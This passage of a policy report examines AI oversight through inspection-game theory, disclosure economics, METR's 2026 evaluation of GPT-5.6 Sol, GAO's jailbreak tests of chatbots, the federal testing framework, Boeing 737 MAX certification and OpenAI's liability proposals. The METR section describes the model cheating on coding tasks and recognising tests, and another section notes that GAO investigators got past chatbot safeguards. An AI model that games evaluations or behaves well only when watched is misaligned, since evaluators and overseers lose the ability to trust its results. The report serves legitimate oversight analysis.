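Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this problem by announcing an inspection rule and credibly committing to it. Developers then comply because they know inspections will continue even if earlier ones found nothing. A statute can supply this commitment by fixing how often inspections happen and funding them in advance. An agency that has to request its budget every year will find it hard to defend inspections that keep finding nothing.

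Developers also shouldn't be able to predict when inspectors will visit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the opponent can count the visits and break the rule more than once. If an agency can make only one visit a year and makes it in January, the developer goes uninspected for the next eleven months.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. If an inspector wrongly accuses 5% of compliant developers, and each accusation lowers the developer's payoff by 2, then inspections that detect a quarter of breaches must cover 87% of releases to deter them, instead of 80%. Safety advocates should therefore take developers' complaints about clumsy auditors seriously.

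### What a passed test proves

Inspecting a model raises a similar question, because a test can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose outsiders think that one in five models like the one on offer is dangerous, and that the test never fails a safe model. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones passes the other 20 along with all 800 safe models, so the chance that a model which passed is dangerous is

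20 ÷ 820 ≈ 0.024.

A test that catches only 30% of dangerous models passes 140 of them, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 140 ÷ 940, or about 0.15. In both cases, the company could announce that its model had passed an independent safety test. That announcement should remove most of an outsider's worry in the first case but barely change it in the second.

Outsiders need to know how often a test detects a dangerous ability that a model is hiding, but companies rarely publicize this rate. An evaluator can estimate it by running the test on models that researchers have trained to have a dangerous ability and hide it. The estimate will be too high if real models hide abilities in ways the researchers didn't think of.

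More tests help if they miss dangerous models for different reasons. If two unrelated tests each catch 30% of dangerous models, passing the second lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 0.15 to 0.11. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds nothing, and a long list of passed tests may contain many that overlap like this.

Repeating a test can also mislead outsiders. Suppose a developer can run the 90% test three times and publish whichever result it likes. If a dangerous model has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 27% chance of passing at least once. A model with a published pass then has a 0.063 chance of being dangerous, more than twice the original figure. A record of every attempt would prevent this by showing outsiders the results the developer left out.

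### How to read a company's silence

The inference that a silent company has bad results comes from research on how sellers disclose product quality. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that buyers can get sellers to disclose almost everything by assuming the worst about whatever a seller withholds.

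Suppose every developer has measured its model's danger on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally common, and wants outsiders to think the figure is low. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume an average danger of 0.5, so developers with lower figures gain by publishing them. Only developers with figures above 0.5 are then still silent, so outsiders raise their estimate for that group to 0.75, and developers between 0.5 and 0.75 publish as well. This continues, without any law requiring disclosure, until only the developer of the most dangerous model is silent, and outsiders can infer its figure from its silence.

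The argument fails if some developers have nothing to publish. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye studied the case where investors can't tell whether a manager has received the information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

Suppose half of the developers have never run the test and outsiders don't know which. The developers that report nothing are then a mix of those with untested models, whose average danger is 0.5, and those that tested and got bad results. Outsiders' estimate of the danger of a silent developer's model settles at about 0.59. Every developer that measured a danger above 0.59 stays silent, so outsiders treat a model with a danger of 0.95 as if it were only slightly worse than average. If just 10% of developers were untested, the estimate would settle at about 0.76, so even a little doubt about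 who has tested makes the most dangerous models look safer than they are.

Legislators can therefore learn a lot by requiring developers to list the tests they have run, even if the results stay confidential. Once outsiders know that a result exists, they can draw conclusions from a refusal to publish it. By contrast, SB 3444's exemption for minor updates would leave outsiders unable to tell whether a missing document meant a small change or an awkward finding.

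### When secrecy is a fair reason to limit access

A developer may refuse inspection even when it has no bad results to hide. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms agreements often fail because of the monitoring they need. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to help its rival attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can reveal cheating without endangering either side. For many weapons no such level exists, so states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

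AI developers face a version of this conflict. An evaluator with full access could leak training methods to a competitor, and each extra copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. But in the inspection game, heavier penalties can make up for shallower inspection, and a legislature can set the penalty, which arms negotiators can rarely do. An inspection that detects a tenth of breaches does not deter them at a penalty of 4, even if it covers every release, but it does at a penalty of 9. A developer with valuable secrets could therefore accept heavier penalties in exchange for less intrusive inspection. If it asks for both confidentiality and a liability shield, it is asking for shallow inspection and light penalties, and compliance would then depend on its goodwill.

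Secrecy is easiest to justify for dangerous details. In 2026, for example, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used prompts that got attack plans out of chatbots, and GAO left those prompts out of its report. Test questions also need to stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

This reasoning doesn't justify hiding the existence of a test, the threshold for failing it or the name of whoever made the decision. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, for decades, the US government has published the encryption key lengths and computing performance that trigger export controls while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials would test their products. When a developer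 says that security rules out disclosure, legislators can ask for a confidential examination with a public threshold and a public verdict.

### What evaluators could measure in 2026

Outside measurement is imprecise even when the developer cooperates. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses coding tasks to estimate a model's "50% time horizon". eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally bases this estimate on more than 100 tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

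This time the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would face. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
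|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its earlier estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top was eight times the bottom under the usual method and almost 900 times the bottom when METR discarded the cheating attempts.

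METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The judgement seems reasonable, but it is less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. The opposite error is also possible, because some models can recognise when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show "substantial situational awareness". A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass and still be dangerous in use. Avenhaus describes a similar problem in Munich, where regular fare dodgers often spotted the ticket inspectors before the inspectors could start work.

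A good test can become much less reliable if dangerous models recognise it. Suppose two-thirds of the dangerous models now recognise the test that catches 90% of them, and behave well while taking it. The test then catches only 30%, and the chance that a model which passed is dangerous rises from 0.024 to 0.15, though the published test report could look exactly the same.

Evaluators can look for signs that a model recognizes a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR had access to this reasoning and credited OpenAI with not training the model to make it look better, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR was also somewhat reassured by the model's cheating, because faults this obvious suggest that OpenAI would notice worse ones. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might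 have learned to evade detection. METR says that traditional tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review and that checking for trade secrets is reasonable. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A proposal that cites such evaluations as a reason to relax the law would be treating them as formal oversight, despite METR's warning.

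### Four levels of access

What an evaluator can establish depends on what the company lets it see. The levels below build on the METR evaluation and on government testing in 2026.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether an ordinary user can get past the safeguards | What the model could do without them |
| Model without safeguards | The most dangerous things the evaluator can get the model to do | How the company monitors and protects the model |
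| Internal records | Whether the company followed its own rules and caught its own failures | Whatever nobody recorded |
| Staff | Who made decisions, under what pressure, and what people noticed but did not write down | The model's abilities, which staff may also misjudge |

One great advantage of testing through the public interface is that the developer can't refuse. In spring 2026 GAO investigators tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT without telling the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). They tested two platforms on planning an explosives attack and two on planning an attack on the electrical grid. The platforms refused some requests and suspended some accounts, but the investigators got past the safeguards on all four in less than 12 hours each and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

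MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. These limits don't affect the main finding, since a single success is enough to show that someone can get past the safeguards. They would have mattered a great deal if the platforms had passed. The tests are weaker evidence of how much the AI helped, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience.

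An evaluator who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model needs a version without safeguards. OpenAI gave METR such a version along with the final one. The evaluator still has to trust that the model under test is the one the company will release, and that its own prompting was good enough to bring out the model's full ability.

Judging the company requires its internal records. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only an AI agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. The full record of the agent's steps is usually on the developer's computers. METR received incident reports that OpenAI chose to share. Such reports help, but an auditor learns more by picking records at random than by reading the company's selection. The auditor also needs copies that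 neither the company nor its models can alter.

Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as why a manager overruled a warning. They are more likely to be frank if the company can't find out who said what or punish them for it. Access to staff is the main advantage of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company.

The right level of access depends on what the public is giving up. Testing through the public interface could not establish whether a developer had earned SB 3444's shield. If a deal relaxes the rules because a model is supposed to be harmless, evaluators need access to at least the version without safeguards. Legislators can reasonably refuse a concession that depends on a fact that cannot be established with the access offered. Anthropic and OpenAI can still limit what outside evaluators see, or do without them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center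 for AI Safety* (2026).

### The federal testing framework

The government could in principle demand more than a private evaluator can, but developers can choose whether to take part in the testing system that President Trump set up on June 2, 2026. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to build a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

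A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days precede the release to partners, which may come earlier than the public release that many news reports cited. They are also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would comply. The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

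An earlier draft proposed a longer window of 90 days, according to PPC Land (2026), which credits a copy that Politico published on May 22. Trump had postponed the signing the day before, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. PPC Land cites an industry adviser who attributed the delay to pushback from the industry and David Sacks. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the shelved draft "nearly identical" to the final order, so the shorter window may have been the main change.

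By the standard of the inspection game, the framework is not an effective deterrent. The developer decides whether an inspection happens, outsiders can't estimate the detection rate because the tests are classified, and the order sets no penalty for skipping inspection or for submitting a dangerous model. Without a penalty, the framework could deter a developer only if getting caught were certain.

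The White House, however, presented the process as a way to help secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own cyber defences, not as a deterrent. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", it said, according to O'Brien (2026), whose *Trump killed his own AI order* reports both statements. A few weeks' warning can help with cyber defence, since officials can look for the software flaws a model can exploit before attackers get hold of the model. The cut from 90 days to 30 matters more for defence than for deterrence, because flaws are often easier to find than to repair. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, made that point about repairs in an analysis that PPC Land summarises. He also expected the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid more invasive rules.

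Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. De Mooy notes that export controls on Anthropic's models led to a nineteen-day shutdown soon after the signing, and that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. She thinks developers probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Such pressure can get companies to hand over models, but it does little for safety unless penalties depend on what the companies do. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, worried that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. A developer that expects to be punished for political reasons has less reason to spend money on compliance, as it would if an inspector often made false accusations.

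Outsiders can't judge the framework's quality because the government has kept it secret. Officials finished it in August 2026 but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Large developers have seen more of it than others. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run, were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right has asked the government to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

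A columnist defended some of this secrecy in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He argued that advance knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could be strategically valuable to the United States, and that the science of testing is so immature that there may not be much to reveal yet. The first point is a fair reason to classify results. The second is hard to accept as a reason for secrecy, because legislators would need to know that the testing process was weak before they relied on it.

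The government also lacks staff and money. The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to muted findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more funding. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so private checks may soon outnumber public ones.

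Congress or the White House could improve the framework without revealing the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, and developers would still be free not to submit a model.

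## Boeing and delegated aircraft certification

AI developers can decline to take part in the federal testing framework, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every American airliner design before airlines can fly it. Despite this power, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 without fully understanding a piece of its flight software, having handed most of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Congress and other investigators later established who knew what at each stage, so the case is a good test of the five questions.

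### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' staff to help certify aircraft for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of whom worked for the manufacturer, and each dealt with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates this work to a whole company. Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 "authorized representatives", employees who decided on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs met the rules. Boeing managers passed information between these employees and the agency. This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

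There are good arguments for delegation. A manufacturer's engineers know their aircraft better than a visiting inspector can, and aviation regulators in other countries delegate too. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had only 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 representatives. The FAA meant to delegate routine work so that its staff could concentrate on designs that were new or critical to safety. Without delegation, it would have had to hire many more engineers or make manufacturers wait.

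Congress expanded delegation in the FAA Reauthorization Act, which President Trump signed on October 5, 2018. The act required the FAA to fully delegate every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual, unless an inspection or investigation later gave it a reason to limit one. Previously, the agency could choose which functions to keep. The act also created an FAA office to improve oversight of the programme. The MAX had already been approved by then, and its first crash happened 24 days after the signing.

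### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail. MCAS used readings from one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

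In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided at a meeting to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that staff had simply decided at the meeting to keep the name MCAS. The meeting record shows that they decided to keep the name only for internal use.

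At first, MCAS could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees at a time, and only during sharp, high-speed manoeuvres that produced strong g-forces. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to set MCAS off. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing did not submit certification documents on the change to the FAA, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

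Some FAA staff learned of the change anyway, as the House committee's account of three offices shows.

| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | What it knew about the 2016 change |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in test flights | Knew, because the change affected its tests, but did not tell the other offices |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised the delegated work | Learned of it after the first crash |
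| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decided what training pilots needed | Learned of it after the first crash, having let Boeing take MCAS out of the pilots' manual |

Several authorized representatives knew of possible problems with MCAS, but none of this information reached the FAA. In June 2016, after a Boeing test pilot had trouble with repeated MCAS activations, one representative asked whether other pilots could cope. Boeing concluded that the problem violated no real requirement and made minor adjustments. Colleagues dismissed another representative's question about faulty sensor readings. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, but other representatives knew that a Boeing pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had judged the result "catastrophic".

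The representatives broke no rule by keeping quiet, because the FAA did not require them to report such concerns. Boeing also paid and supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that before ODA "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if representatives did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought ODA had removed that check.

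The FAA meanwhile gave up more of its own checks. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated those to Boeing too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned, concluded that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the plane's other controls. The panel already knew about the crashes, but this conclusion is still the best evidence that delegation contributed to them. However, the FAA's own test pilots knew about the change to MCAS and did not pass it on, which could have happened without any delegation.

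### The crashes and the penalties

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had recovered from the same fault on the same plane because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabilizer.

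The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, according to The Columbian. By then, a separate FAA risk assessment had estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13.

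The House committee's report blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and concealment, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two of their leaders had already stressed that the FAA followed the process in force at the time, AJOT reported. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) agreed in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. It also found that the process had left the FAA without a full understanding of Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash, and that ODA did not ensure that representatives were independent. These findings reflect worse on delegation than a breach of procedure would have, because the system failed even though both sides followed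 it.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA group that decides on pilot training, and Boeing admitted concealing the MCAS changes from that group, according to Constantine Cannon (2021). Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Settles 737 Max Fraud Charge With $2.5 Billion Agreement* (2021) reports that under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing cooperated. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, according to AINonline's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). The criminal penalty was therefore less than a tenth of the total.

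### The 2020 reform and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve new authorized representatives at airliner manufacturers and forbids supervisors to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The act addresses several of the failures behind MCAS, but an expert panel it set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing managers could still retaliate against representatives, for instance through their pay. As of June 2026, the FAA had still not carried out the inspector general's recommendation to update the rule under which it approved the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design.

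On January 5, 2024, two days before the deferred prosecution agreement expired, a door plug, which is a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had removed the panel at the factory and put it back without its four bolts, and that nobody recorded the removal. The 2020 act could do little about this, because it dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs.

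Taking work back from Boeing did not prevent the Alaska Airlines accident. Besides an approved design, each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA used to let Boeing issue. The FAA withdrew that right for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA inspectors were therefore issuing the MAX certificates when the Alaska Airlines plane left the factory, and they didn't notice that the bolts were missing. An inspector who sees only the finished plane is unlikely to find a fault behind a cabin panel when the paperwork doesn't mention it.

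After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 planes again, with the FAA and Boeing alternating weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch the production line, where they would have been more likely to notice the missing bolts. It also kept enough of the certification work to compare its results with Boeing's and to take over the rest again.

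In the criminal case, the Justice Department declared in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, which Boeing disputed. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department settled for a non-prosecution agreement, and the judge dismissed the charge that November. The penalty for breach depended on new negotiations, which took a year and a half.

### The five questions before October 2018

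Anyone could have worked out from public documents what to compare each change with. Few people wanted the FAA to do all the work itself, so the realistic alternative to ODA was the older system, in which the agency chose and supervised individual engineers. The alternative to the 2018 law was to let the agency continue deciding which tasks to keep. Compared with these alternatives, both changes reduced oversight in return for speed and savings in staff time.

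Boeing's support for delegation did not show how careful it was, because any manufacturer gains from approving its own work, and a careless one gains more by avoiding awkward findings. Outsiders could, however, look at the company's record. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations against Boeing, mostly over its failure to fix known problems or report them on time. Boeing settled them that December under terms that barred the two top managers of its ODA programme from advocating for the company, which suggests that the FAA already doubted their independence.

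The FAA also fairly clearly conceded first, handing over the work before it strengthened its supervision. It opened its dedicated ODA office in March 2019, the month of the second crash. It could legally take tasks back, but its engineers lost touch with work they no longer did. The international panel thought this may have left those reviewing the MAX without the technical insight to judge it. Unions representing FAA staff had warned the agency in February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, that audits after approval were unlikely to find unsafe designs.

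Outsiders could only partly answer the question about checking. In a 2015 audit, the inspector general reported that the FAA had no thorough way to decide how many people it needed to oversee ODA, and that the FAA's findings often concerned paperwork errors. A reader could have inferred that the agency depended on Boeing to volunteer its problems. But nobody outside could have known that Boeing was already holding some back, because the simulator result and the survey on undue pressure were internal. They came out after the crashes, when the committee demanded records and a whistleblower came forward.

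The penalties for failure were weak, and the FAA had announced them publicly. Under the 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million over five years if it fell short. The full $36 million was less than 0.05% of its gross profit from 2010 to 2015. The FAA could also choose not to collect the additional amount. *The Washington Post* reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the agency had not yet imposed the extra penalty. The FAA collected $5.4 million in 2021.

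These answers would have shown that the arrangement was weak, but not that MCAS was dangerous. The answers were much the same for Boeing's other recent work, and most of those planes flew safely. Predicting a crash from a bad score on the five questions would have been wrong for years. The questions are more useful for deciding how much protection to keep in case something goes wrong.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

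Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while flying more than 10 million flights a year. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, repeated the figure to foreign regulators in May 2019, two months after the Ethiopian crash. It leaves out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, although the planes were American and FAA-certified. Better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance also contributed to the record, so it is hard to say how much credit delegation deserves. But the record does show that a system in which companies do most of the checking can be very safe.

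A special committee that the Transportation Department set up after the crashes offered another defence, reporting that all the experts it consulted said certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane told a Senate committee that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern systems for alerting the crew. This dispute is about how to certify a variant of an old design, and it doesn't settle whether the FAA should have kept the MCAS review instead of delegating it.

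Aircraft safety is also easier to assess than AI safety. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can test parts until they break and use decades of data to estimate whether a design meets that figure. Crashes are obvious, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. AI regulators have no agreed failure rate to enforce and little data for estimating how often AI systems fail. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, which an aircraft cannot do.

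MCAS was certified despite these advantages because its safety case relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Pilots' reactions are the part of aviation closest to AI, where much of the danger depends on what people do with a system. The argument from expertise is weaker for AI because developers cannot fully explain their models' behaviour, whereas Boeing's engineers could explain why MCAS moved the tail. The argument from scarce staff is stronger because the government's AI testing centre is so small.

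The grounding of the MAX also bears on preemption. Foreign regulators could ground the plane before the FAA did because they had kept authority over planes in their airspace. A federal ceiling on AI rules would take that ability to act first away from American states. A manufacturer might fairly reply that dozens of separate certification regimes would make aircraft impossible to sell. Aviation regulators deal with this by largely accepting one another's approvals while keeping the right to ground a plane.

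In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed the FAA as a model for AI regulation, alongside a legislative proposal from Anthropic. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for specified dangers, and the government could block a release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. This would avoid ODA's central weakness, because the developer's employees would not be the ones approving its models. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may eventually need stricter controls than aircraft do, as weaponizable nuclear materials do.

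The proposal would still need to settle who picks and pays the testers, how many inspectors would supervise them, and what the testers must report. Boeing's representatives could keep quiet about MCAS because no reporting rule covered what they had noticed. A law based on this model should therefore require testers to tell the government about any serious danger they find, even if no test covers it.

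## OpenAI's proposals for relief from state law and liability

Since March 2025, OpenAI has made or supported three proposals that combined safety measures with relief from state law or lawsuits. Its terms changed considerably over fifteen months, partly in response to criticism, and the details of the proposals matter more than the headlines about them.

### The March 2025 submission

Early in 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI strategy. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) proposed a partnership with the federal government that companies could join on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials would learn about the companies' models and could set up testing at secure federal sites. Companies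 would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models.

Lehane openly described this as an exchange in which the government would get access in return for relief from 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That number overstates the burden because it included bills on every AI topic, while the preemption he specified covered only frontier model security. His one example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, and California did not enact its frontier law until that September. OpenAI was mostly asking for relief from laws that states had not yet passed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) nevertheless observed that preemption could eliminate all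 the pending bills at once, which would have been a much bigger concession.

In the submission, Lehane mainly argued that state laws would slow only the American side of the race with China, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He thought America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The difference in enforcement is real, but its importance depends on how much a given rule slows a developer. SB 1047's shutdown obligations might have slowed one noticeably, but publishing a safety plan would not.

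In August 2025 Lehane wrote to Newsom with a narrower request, that California treat companies complying with federal or international frameworks as having met its own rules. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds called this "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that companies would shop for the easiest regulator. Such arrangements are also a common way to spare companies duplicate paperwork, and they do little harm if the other framework is equally strict. Under the Illinois bill, meeting another framework would instead protect companies from lawsuits.

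### Whom SB 3444 would have protected, and from what

According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for harm as long as they had published their safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would have covered any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations or more than $100 million of computing power.

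The shield covered only the largest harms, so, oddly, victims could lose the right to sue because more people were hurt. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon. If the weapon kills or seriously injures 99 people, the victims and their families can sue the developer for negligence, but if it kills or seriously injures 100, none of them can.

A developer might answer that it can insure against smaller claims but that one catastrophe could bankrupt it. PPC Land reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring companies to carry insurance for catastrophes, because insurers would then have to estimate how large the risks are. The nuclear industry has a similar system. American law holds the operator of a nuclear plant responsible for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and the industry's insurance pools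 paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, warned against copying only part of this model. He said that scientists broadly agree on how to prevent nuclear accidents, so government can regulate the industry as well as help cover its losses, but that there is no comparable agreement about AI yet.

The better defence of a liability shield is that developers should not be liable for other people's crimes. The White House took this view in its legislative framework of March 2026, which recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, notes that companies generally aren't liable for how others use a lawful product, although courts can hold them responsible for a defective design. This defence fits the part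 of SB 3444 about weapons, since somebody chose to build the weapon, but not the part about an AI that acts without meaningful human intervention. There may then be no criminal to blame, and the victims could be able to sue only the business that was running the AI.

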